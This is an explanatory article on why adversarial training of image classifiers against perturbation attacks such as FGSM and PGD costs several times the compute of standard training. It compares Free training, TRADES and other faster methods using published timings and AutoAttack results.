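# The computational cost of adversarial training and ways to reduce it

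## What adversarial training does at each step

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Before each weight update, the training program searches for a small change to each image in the current batch that makes the network's error as large as possible, then trains on the changed images. This search, called the inner attack, makes adversarial training take several times as much computation as standard training on unmodified data. Researchers have accepted the extra computation because most other defences failed when properly attacked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few that had held up.

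### Adversarial examples and the radius

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) created the best-known adversarial example by adding a pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern was too faint for a person to notice, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon. The largest change to any value in the picture was about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

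A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255, which programs usually divide by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each colour value. The radius ε is the largest size δ may have. Most of the literature measures that size with the ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity"), which is the largest absolute change in the list. The bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε therefore lets every value change at once, provided that none changes by more than ε. At ε = 8/255, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That radius is usual for the small images of the CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 is usual for the larger images of ImageNet.

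Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes do so much harm. A layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of *n* inputs by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Since ε stays fixed however large *n* is, invisible changes to many inputs (3,072 for a colour image 32 pixels square) add up to a large change in the sum. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and training on it gives little protection. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Two networks trained on randomly perturbed digits misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. The perturbation has to point in a damaging direction, and finding that direction takes compute.

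### The objective

The standard statement of the problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights, and *L* the loss, which is large when the network's output is badly wrong. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of an image can cause. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data 𝒟. Standard training also minimizes an average loss, but without the inner maximum.

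If the worst-case loss is small enough, no allowed perturbation fools the network, which is a much stronger property than resistance to a particular attack. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports exact checks only for small networks on MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, a third of the radius used in training. Training therefore relies on an approximation to the maximum, and most proposals for speeding up adversarial training use a faster approximation.

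### Two attacks, FGSM and PGD

Both standard attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which takes two passes through the network to compute. The forward pass runs the image through the layers in order to produce the output and the loss. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back through the same layers to get the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each quantity in the network changed slightly. Standard training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack continues the backward pass to the pixels and uses the gradient with respect to the image, without changing the weights.

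The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, needs one forward and one backward pass:

$$\delta = \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full radius ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This is the best possible attack within that radius if the loss is a linear function of the pixels, and also for logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers. In a deep network the loss curves, so the gradient at the original image can be a bad guide to the loss ε away.

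Projected gradient descent with K steps, PGD-K, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one. It starts from a random point x⁰ within the radius and repeats, K times:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The step size is α. The projection Π clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range. For example, if a colour value is 120, ε is 8 and α is 2, a random start might move the value to 123. If the gradient is positive for the next three steps, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection clips to 128. If the gradient's sign then flips because the other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 126. Each step requires its own forward and backward pass.

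Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with those settings and K = 7. To test whether PGD gets close to the true maximum, they attacked individual images, each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the loss levelled off after a few steps and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better. The evidence came from a handful of images, but it was consistent with their results from other attacks on the trained networks.

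### One training step

With those pieces, a single step of PGD adversarial training goes as follows.

1. Draw a minibatch, a small random batch of training images (128 is common), with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the inner attack: a random start for each image, then K rounds of forward pass, backward pass, step and projection.
3. Run one more forward pass and one more backward pass on the attacked images, this time for the gradient with respect to the weights.
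4. Move the weights a little way against that gradient, throw the perturbations away, and draw the next minibatch.

With K = 7, the attack uses seven of the eight pairs of forward and backward passes in each training step. Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used an even mixture of clean and attacked ones.

The third step treats the perturbation as a constant, although a change in the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient computed this way is still a descent direction for the min-max objective if the loss is smooth and the perturbation maximises it. Neither condition holds in practice, because networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily throughout training.

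Adversarial training can fail completely if the inner attack is too crude. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2018) reports that a network trained at a large radius with FGSM instead of PGD fitted the narrow family of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD, a failure related to what later work calls catastrophic overfitting. The paper also reports that robustness requires a bigger network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, and the CIFAR-10 experiments made the layers ten times wider. The extra width adds computation to every pass, in addition to the extra passes that adversarial training requires.

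### Measuring the result

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may perturb each image within the radius. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255.

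Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on clean images than standard models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the two where standard accuracy was available for exactly the same architecture. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. A claim that a method matches PGD training with less compute therefore needs to be supported by both clean and robust accuracy.

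Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. A stronger attack may succeed on an image where a weaker one fails, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

Defences that use little compute are especially likely to fail against stronger attacks, since a network can learn to resist the weak attack it trained on and little else. In an extreme case reported by Wong and colleagues, a network trained with plain FGSM reached 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

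PGD can also make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to its usual loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. One network they tested had 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, but 40.22% against their full test.

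AutoAttack tests robustness with a fixed set of four attacks that have no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so vanishing gradients do not stop it. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The standard settings allow up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further forward passes per image, which is practical for a final evaluation but far too slow to repeat throughout training.

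Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. These gaps matter when comparing the cost of training methods, as in their results for PGD training and three faster methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Among the faster methods, "free" adversarial training uses each backward pass for both the attack and the weight update. The FGSM variant of Wong and colleagues starts from a random perturbation. Bilateral adversarial training takes a single attack step and alters the labels as well as the images.

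| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as first reported | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Free | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| FGSM, random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Bilateral | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |

The bilateral method was fast and far ahead of PGD training on the reported figures, but it is nearly 15 points behind under AutoAttack. Free training and the FGSM variant lose about as much accuracy under AutoAttack as PGD training does, though the FGSM variant overtakes free training. The networks differ in size, so the rows are not a clean comparison of methods. For fast training methods, an AutoAttack figure is much safer to rely on, and a PGD figure alone is best treated as an upper bound.

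Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the leaderboard's standard test and invited outsiders to submit attacks designed against particular defences, and some of these attacks have worked. In the April 2026 listing, one CIFAR-10 model has an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, which a further attack cut to 73.10%. The top-ranked model has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

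### The image sets

Almost all the experiments on cost use four collections of labelled photographs.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Usual image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 224 × 224 |

A pass on CIFAR-100 takes the same compute as one on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 is much harder, with only 500 training images per class. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 is about 43%. The number of images determines how many passes an epoch (one run through the training set) takes, and the number of pixels largely determines the compute per pass. ImageNet has about 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10 and 49 times as many pixels in each. The gap in compute is smaller than the product of these ratios because networks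 built for ImageNet shrink the images in their first layers, but it is still very large.

CIFAR-10 dominates the literature because training on it takes relatively little compute. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes this reliance, arguing that perturbations of 8/255 are so unrealistically strong that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on such small images do not carry over to larger ones. The first point matters less when comparing how much compute training methods need, since every method faces the same radius. The second is a good reason to check whether a shortcut has been tested on ImageNet.

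With Wong and colleagues' single-step method, one epoch of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 25 seconds on one graphics processor. On ImageNet, with a larger network and four of the same processors, an epoch took 20 minutes with images shrunk to 160 pixels and 96 minutes at full size.

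## Counting the cost of multi-step attacks

The cost multiplier of an adversarial training method is the compute of one of its training steps divided by the compute of one standard training step, for the same network and batch size. The usual rule of thumb for PGD-K is K + 1. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that each attack step takes about as much compute as a weight update, so K attack steps and one update make K + 1. The rule gives 8 for PGD-7 and 11 for PGD-10. These figures are somewhat too high, because the backward pass of an attack step needs only about half the arithmetic of the backward pass that updates the weights.

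### One training step, counted in forward passes

Almost all the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication or convolution, which is the same kind of operation. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its weights *W* by its input *A* to get its output. In the backward pass, the layer does two multiplications with δ, which here is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, no longer the perturbation. One combines δ with *A* to get the gradient for the weights. The other combines δ with *W* to get the gradient for the layer's input, which the backward pass uses in the previous layer. Each takes about as much computation as the forward multiplication, so a backward pass takes about as much as two forward passes.

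The research organisation Epoch AI did this count and checked it with a profiler, a program that records the operations a network performs. The backward pass can take between one and three times as much computation as the forward pass, but it takes about twice as much for deep networks trained with large batches. In the first layer the two passes take equal computation, because standard training does not need the gradient with respect to the pixels. The profiler miscounted some operations, so the check was approximate.

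A standard training step therefore costs about three forward passes. An attack step uses only the gradient of the pixels, so its backward pass can skip one of the two multiplications in every layer. That leaves one forward pass and a backward pass of about equal cost, or two units in all. Adding the weight update on the attacked images gives

$$\text{cost multiplier of PGD-}K=\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

| Attack steps K | Cost of one training step, in forward passes | Cost multiplier | K + 1 rule |
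|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 11 |
| 40 | 83 | 27.7 | 41 |

The rule overstates the computation needed for long attacks by nearly half. It is exact if the program computes the weight gradients at every attack step and then discards them, because each attack step then takes three units.

### The count for ten-step TRADES

Many of the most robust CIFAR-10 models are trained with TRADES, a loss that adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. The inner attack perturbs the image to make that difference as large as possible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used an operation counter to measure its training loop and found that it takes 27 times as much computation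 as one forward pass.

| Part of the training step | Forward passes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on the clean images, for the predictions that the attack compares against | 1 | 1 |
| Ten attack steps at two units each | 20 | 21 |
| Forward passes on the clean and the attacked images, for the loss | 2 | 23 |
| Backward pass for the weights, over both sets of images | 4 | 27 |

The last entry is 4 instead of 2 because the loss depends on two sets of images, which doubles the batch. Dividing 27 by 3 gives a multiplier of 9, compared with 7.7 for plain PGD-10. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a program could save one forward pass by keeping the clean predictions from the start of the step.

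Simply counting passes makes TRADES seem to need barely more computation than PGD-10. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster attacks, lists 11 forward and 11 backward passes for PGD-10, and 12 forward and 11 backward for TRADES. By the method above, however, the TRADES entry is equivalent to 12 + 10 + 4 = 26 forward passes, which matches Bartoldson and colleagues' 27 once the one saving is applied.

### Measured training times

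Published training times provide a test of both formulas. Shafahi and colleagues timed a 32-layer Wide ResNet, a residual network with ten times the usual number of channels in each layer. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports training times for a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Runs | Attack | Adversarial training, minutes | Standard training, minutes | Measured ratio | (2K + 3)/3 | K + 1 |
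|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 | 5,418 | 780 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 2,053 | 811 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 | 5,157 | 811 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-3 | 1,134 | 233 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 2,713 | 233 | 11.6 | 7.7 | 11 |

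The ratios from Shafahi and colleagues fall between those given by the two formulas. Their CIFAR-100 runs are the better test because the team trained all three networks itself, whereas the PGD-7 network for CIFAR-10 came from Mądry and colleagues. Going from two attack steps to seven added 3,104 minutes, or 621 per step. Subtracting two steps from the PGD-2 time leaves 811 minutes, which equals the measured time of standard training. An attack step therefore took 0.77 times as long as a standard training step, compared with 0.67 under the operation count and 1 under the K + 1 rule.

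*Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, by Zhan, Wang and Xiong, opens with the same ratio of 11.6, giving 45.22 hours for adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10 and 3.88 hours for standard training. These are the 2,713 and 233 minutes in the table, which they cite from Zhang and colleagues. The ratio is above even the K + 1 rule and is probably not a fair measure of the time per training step. Zhang and colleagues also timed PGD-5, at 1,574 minutes, and across their three PGD runs each attack step added about 226 minutes. Extrapolating to zero attack steps gives about 460 minutes for standard training, twice what they measured. They trained the PGD networks for 105 epochs but don't give the number for the standard run. If it was about half as many, that would explain the gap, and PGD-10 would take about 5.9 times as long as standard training for the same number of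 epochs.

More recent timings also show that an attack step takes much less time than a full training step. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models the time of an epoch as a fixed term for standard training, about 5.5 seconds from its rounded figures, plus about 2.6 seconds for each attack step. An attack step therefore takes a little under half as long as a standard step. Zhan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a much smaller network, in 36 minutes with a one-step attack and in 162 minutes with PGD-10, which implies that an attack step takes about 0.64 times as long as a standard step. Their TRADES run took 185 minutes, 1.14 times as long as PGD-10, compared with the 1.17 expected from the operation counts of 27 and 23.

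Across these timings, an attack step takes about 0.5 to 0.85 times as long as a standard training step, and PGD-10 training takes about 6 to 9.5 times as long as standard training. The formula (2K + 3)/3 falls in the middle of that range. It estimates the amount of arithmetic well but the running time only roughly.

### FLOPs, elapsed time and GPU-hours

Papers give the cost of training in FLOPs, elapsed time or GPU-hours. FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are individual additions and multiplications, and their number depends only on the network and the training procedure. Elapsed time also depends on the hardware and the program. GPU-hours are elapsed time multiplied by the number of graphics processors, so the 162 minutes that Zhan and colleagues needed on four processors come to 10.8 GPU-hours.

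A GPU rarely works at its advertised speed. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% of peak speed for large language models and 40% for other models when estimating FLOPs from GPU time, though they say they are unsure of the best figures. Some speed is lost to fixed overhead. Starting each operation, allocating memory and synchronising processors take time however few images there are to process. Zhan and colleagues measured the effect by running a ten-step attack on growing numbers of images. With ResNet-18 on four powerful GPUs, the attack took about as long on six minibatches of 128 images as on one. With the larger WideResNet-34-10 on a single weaker GPU, the time began to rise at an eighth of a minibatch.

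Where the overhead takes up most of the time, saving FLOPs may not save time. On the four GPUs, a method that attacks only the most informative images, typically 20% to 40% of each batch, took 173 minutes, while ordinary PGD-10 training took 162. The same overhead can make an attack step take more than its theoretical two-thirds of a training step, because the multiplications it skips account for little of the time. Work done once per training step, such as loading the images and updating the weights, lowers that fraction. Extra GPUs help only up to a point, since they can split up the images in a batch but not the attack steps, each of which starts from the result of the one before.

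FLOPs are better for comparing methods across laboratories, while GPU-hours are closer to what a laboratory pays. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares methods in FLOPs and reports that the whole project used about 800 GPU-hours. Its jobs ran on three types of GPU, depending on what was free on a shared cluster. Pass counts are the least reliable of the common measures because passes vary in length. The 2026 paper on low-rank expansions replaces the whole inner attack with a single gradient computation, but its forward pass is so much longer that an epoch takes as long as one with 2.8 PGD steps.

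### Memory

PGD training needs several times the compute of standard training but hardly any more memory. The backward pass needs the input of every layer to compute the gradient of the weights, so the forward pass stores these inputs for the whole batch, and they take up most of the memory. An attack step needs only the weights, which are already in memory, and the slope of each activation function, which takes one bit per value for the common ReLU function. In principle, an attack step can therefore run in less memory than a training step. PGD training still can't use a smaller GPU, because the weight update at the end of every training step needs the full amount.

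Using more attack steps also does not require more memory. The program can discard everything from one step before it begins the next, keeping only the current perturbation, which takes about 1.5 megabytes for 128 CIFAR images. PGD training treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights. If the update accounted for how the perturbation depends on the weights, the program would have to keep all K steps. SORA gives PGD-2 and PGD-10 the same memory scaling as standard training, but TRADES needs about three times as much because its weight update uses clean and attacked images together.

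### Costs outside the multiplier

A larger network or more training images increases the computation for standard and adversarial training in the same proportion, so the total grows but the multiplier stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the FLOPs of their ten-step TRADES runs were always within 1% of 7,822 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of images processed, counting repeats. By that formula, a WideResNet-34-10 with 46 million weights needs about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for 105 epochs on CIFAR-10. Their most robust model took more than 10²¹ FLOPs, over 500 times as many, with the same multiplier of 9.

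The difference comes from a larger network and far more data. Tripling the width of a 28-layer Wide ResNet increased it from 6 million weights to 53 million. The training images were mostly synthetic, made by generative models because CIFAR-10 is small, and the best model processed 500 million images, as many as in 10,000 ordinary epochs. Generating the synthetic images took additional computation. Longer schedules also increase computation, though by less, so when a 105-epoch adversarial run is compared with a shorter standard run, the ratio partly reflects the difference in schedule length.

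Adversarial training also requires much more compute for evaluation than standard training does. Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that testing with 20 to 100 PGD steps takes 40 to 200 times as much compute as ordinary prediction, or two forward passes per step. Zhan and colleagues keep the version of each network that does best against PGD-20 during training. Running that test on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after every epoch would add about 36% to the compute of PGD-10 training. AutoAttack needs up to 8,800 forward passes per image at its standard settings. A single evaluation at that limit would take as much compute as 77 epochs of PGD-10 training, although images that fail early need fewer passes. Partly for this reason, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws, which predict robustness from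 model and dataset size, to the loss under a 40-step PGD attack and used AutoAttack only for their final models. Accuracy under the PGD attack tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

Tuning multiplies the compute needed for adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues tested batch sizes and learning rates in preliminary runs, and report 238 training runs and more than 10²² FLOPs in total. Fast methods can need extra tuning, which is not included in their compute per step.

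## Free adversarial training by replaying minibatches

PGD-7 training runs eight backward passes for each weight update and uses only the last of them to change the weights. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, uses every backward pass for both an attack step and a weight update. This adds almost no computation because standard training already computes the gradient with respect to the input of every layer except the first. Computing the gradient for the image takes one more multiplication, in the first layer.

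But one backward pass allows only one attack step, which makes a weak attack. Shafahi and colleagues get more steps by training on the same minibatch *m* times in a row, which they call minibatch replay.

### The algorithm

Free-*m* starts with a perturbation δ of zero and divides the planned number of epochs by *m*. For every minibatch, it repeats these steps *m* times:

1. Add δ to the images and run one forward pass.
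2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, averaged over the minibatch, and the gradient with respect to each image.
3. Move the weights a little way against their gradient, as in standard training.
4. Add ε times the sign of the image gradient to δ, and clip every value of δ to between −ε and ε.

The algorithm does not reset the perturbation δ between minibatches, so the δ it computed for one image becomes the starting point for an unrelated image in the next minibatch.

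For example, if a colour value is 120, the radius is 8 and the perturbation is still zero, the first replay trains on 120. If the gradient is positive, the second replay trains on 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value returns to 120, and another negative gradient takes it to 112. Since each step is as large as the radius, each value of δ can only be −8, 0 or 8, whereas PGD-7 with steps of 2 can also reach values in between. The last attack step on each minibatch comes too late to affect training on those images, so with *m* = 8, seven attack steps affect the training on each image, as many as in PGD-7.

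Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation made for one minibatch should suit the next, and suggested that reusing it helps mainly because the attack then starts from a nonzero point. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with single-step training. Starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy, starting from random noise gave 44.01%, and starting from zero gave a network with no robustness. Reusing the old perturbation seems to be an adequate substitute for a random start, but not an improvement on it.

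### What "free" means

For the same planned number of epochs, Free-*m* makes as many forward passes, backward passes and weight updates as standard training, so it takes about as long. Shafahi and colleagues measured 785 minutes for Free-8 on CIFAR-10, five more than for standard training.

Free training has two drawbacks compared with PGD training. It updates the weights after every attack step instead of holding them fixed while the attack runs, so each step uses a gradient from a slightly outdated network. It also returns to each image less often, since eight replays reduce the 205 epochs of the CIFAR-10 schedule to about 26 passes through the data.

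Shafahi and colleagues expected that replay might make the network less accurate on new images. It might also cause forgetting, because if the most informative images of a class were all in the first few minibatches, the network would train for most of the epoch without them. To measure the harm from replay alone, they applied it to standard training with no attack. Clean accuracy fell sharply for large *m*, but even with 16 replays it stayed above that of PGD-7 training, which reaches 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100.

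Wong and colleagues found that a shorter schedule helps PGD training more than Free training, which reduces Free training's advantage.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shafahi and colleagues trained a 32-layer Wide ResNet at a radius of 8/255 and tested it with PGD-20.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 78.84% | 0.00% |
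| Free, *m* = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 69.20% | 15.37% |
| Free, *m* = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 65.28% | 20.64% |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| Free, *m* = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 59.27% | 25.15% |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 59.87% | 22.76% |

Clean accuracy falls with every increase in *m*, while robust accuracy peaks at *m* = 8. Unlike extra PGD steps, extra replays take no extra compute, so *m* can be chosen on accuracy alone. On CIFAR-10, Free-8 trained in about a seventh of the time PGD-7 took, with robust accuracy about one point higher and clean accuracy 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it had higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD-7. Across five runs of Free-8 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was below 0.2 points.

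Free training reached 48.03% accuracy under PGD-20 with a wider network, larger batches and ten replays. YOPO, Zhang and colleagues' method, reached 47.98% at best. Free-*m* is in effect a special case of YOPO, YOPO-*m*-1.

Free training's small lead over PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 disappeared under AutoAttack, where Croce and Hein found the Free network 2.6 points behind. The improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss alone reduced the Free network's accuracy to 43.66%. The version that uses the scale-independent loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn reduced it to 41.64%.

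Free training does not appear to work by hiding the gradient from attackers. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the network with 51.95% accuracy, so it was much weaker than the attacks that follow the gradient. If the gradients were misleading, Square Attack would probably have been the stronger one. Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss around two test images and found it as smooth and flat as that of a PGD-trained network.

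### The ImageNet run

Previously, only laboratories with large clusters had done adversarial training on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects, one that used 53 P100 GPUs and one that used 128 of the newer V100s. Both trained against targeted attacks, which try to make the model output one particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label, are harder to resist, and researchers usually test them at smaller radii.

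Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against untargeted attacks in about two days on a single machine with four P100 GPUs. Their main result is 40% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255, half the usual radius for ImageNet, and their best setting scored slightly above 40%.

| Training method, radius 2/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.04% | 0.04% |
| Free, *m* = 2 | 71.21% | 36.25% |
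| Free, *m* = 4 | 64.45% | 43.40% |
| Free, *m* = 6 | 60.64% | 41.89% |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 58.12% | 40.00% |

Four replays worked best here, compared with eight on the CIFAR datasets, and more replays reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues reran the public code with *m* = 4 on their own machine and got almost the same result, 43.28% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts. The run took 52 hours and made 23 passes through the data.

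At 4/255, Free training produced a clearly less robust model than training with even a two-step PGD attack. On a ResNet-50, Free-4 reached 60.21% clean accuracy and 31.82% accuracy under PGD-100 after 3,016 minutes of training. PGD-2 training reached 64.13% and 36.32% but took 10,435 minutes, 3.46 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the robustness gap by using Free training on a larger network. Their ResNet-152 reached 64.45% and 35.99%. ResNet-152 takes about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50, so this run would still take about 30% less time than PGD-2 training on ResNet-50. The larger network also needs more compute for every prediction.

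### Free training in a 2026 benchmark

Shafahi and colleagues could compare their CIFAR-10 networks only with a PGD network that another team had trained. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods, using the same network and schedule for every method on a given dataset. They used weight averaging with every method, which means keeping a running average of the weights during training and using the averaged network at the end. They also ran PGD training without it.

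| Dataset | Measure | Free | PGD | PGD with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 75.20% | 85.35% | 82.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 44.34% | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 48.98% | 59.11% | 57.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 21.76% | 21.44% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 36.06% | 51.37% | 48.07% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAttack | 13.51% | 17.04% | 19.77% |

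Free training matches plain PGD's robust accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets, as it did in 2019, but it now uses weight averaging and its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. PGD with weight averaging is the fairer comparison, and Free training's robust accuracy is 5 to 6 points below it on all three datasets. The clean-accuracy gap grows from 7 points on CIFAR-10 to 12 on Tiny-ImageNet. Variation between random seeds does not explain these results, because it changed Free training's AutoAttack accuracy by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points.

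The schedule may be part of the reason. Pan and Yao trained for 100 epochs and do not state the number of replays. If they replayed each minibatch eight times and divided the number of epochs by eight, the network made only about 12 passes through the data, half as many as in the original CIFAR-10 runs.

Free training took 1,979 seconds on CIFAR-10, 28% of the time for PGD with weight averaging. Training with single-step FGSM took almost the same time, 1,996 seconds, although it needs two forward and two backward passes per weight update and Free training needs only one of each. The paper does not explain why Free training was not much faster.

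Researchers still use Free training when PGD training would take too long. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of whether robust models are useful for attacking other models, uses it for all its adversarially trained networks.

### Recycled gradients and batch normalization

*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that recycling a gradient can also destabilize training. The paper builds on AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images together to improve accuracy on clean, corrupted and stylized photographs, and is not presented as a defense against attackers. With a five-step attack, AdvProp needs seven times as many passes as standard training. Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, with one step from a random start, and recycles the gradient from that step, so the noisy images from the attack serve as additional training data without extra passes. Unlike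 Free training, it adds the recycled gradient to those from the clean and attacked images and updates the weights only once.

The problem came from batch normalization, a common layer that rescales its input to a standard mean and variance. The layer uses the current minibatch's mean and variance during training, but switches to running averages from many minibatches for testing. Attack programs usually run the network in test mode, which is harmless when they need only the image gradient. Recycling also uses the attack's weight gradient to update the network. When Mei and colleagues combined recycling with the running averages, the loss became NaN, the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation.

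They conjecture that the cause was inconsistent gradient paths, because the update mixed gradients computed under two different kinds of normalization. A plausible mechanism involves the size of the weights. With minibatch statistics, doubling the weights just before a normalization layer changes nothing, since the layer divides the doubling out, so the gradient does not push the weights to grow. With fixed running averages, the doubling passes through to the output, and the gradient can push the weights in a direction that the other passes do not correct.

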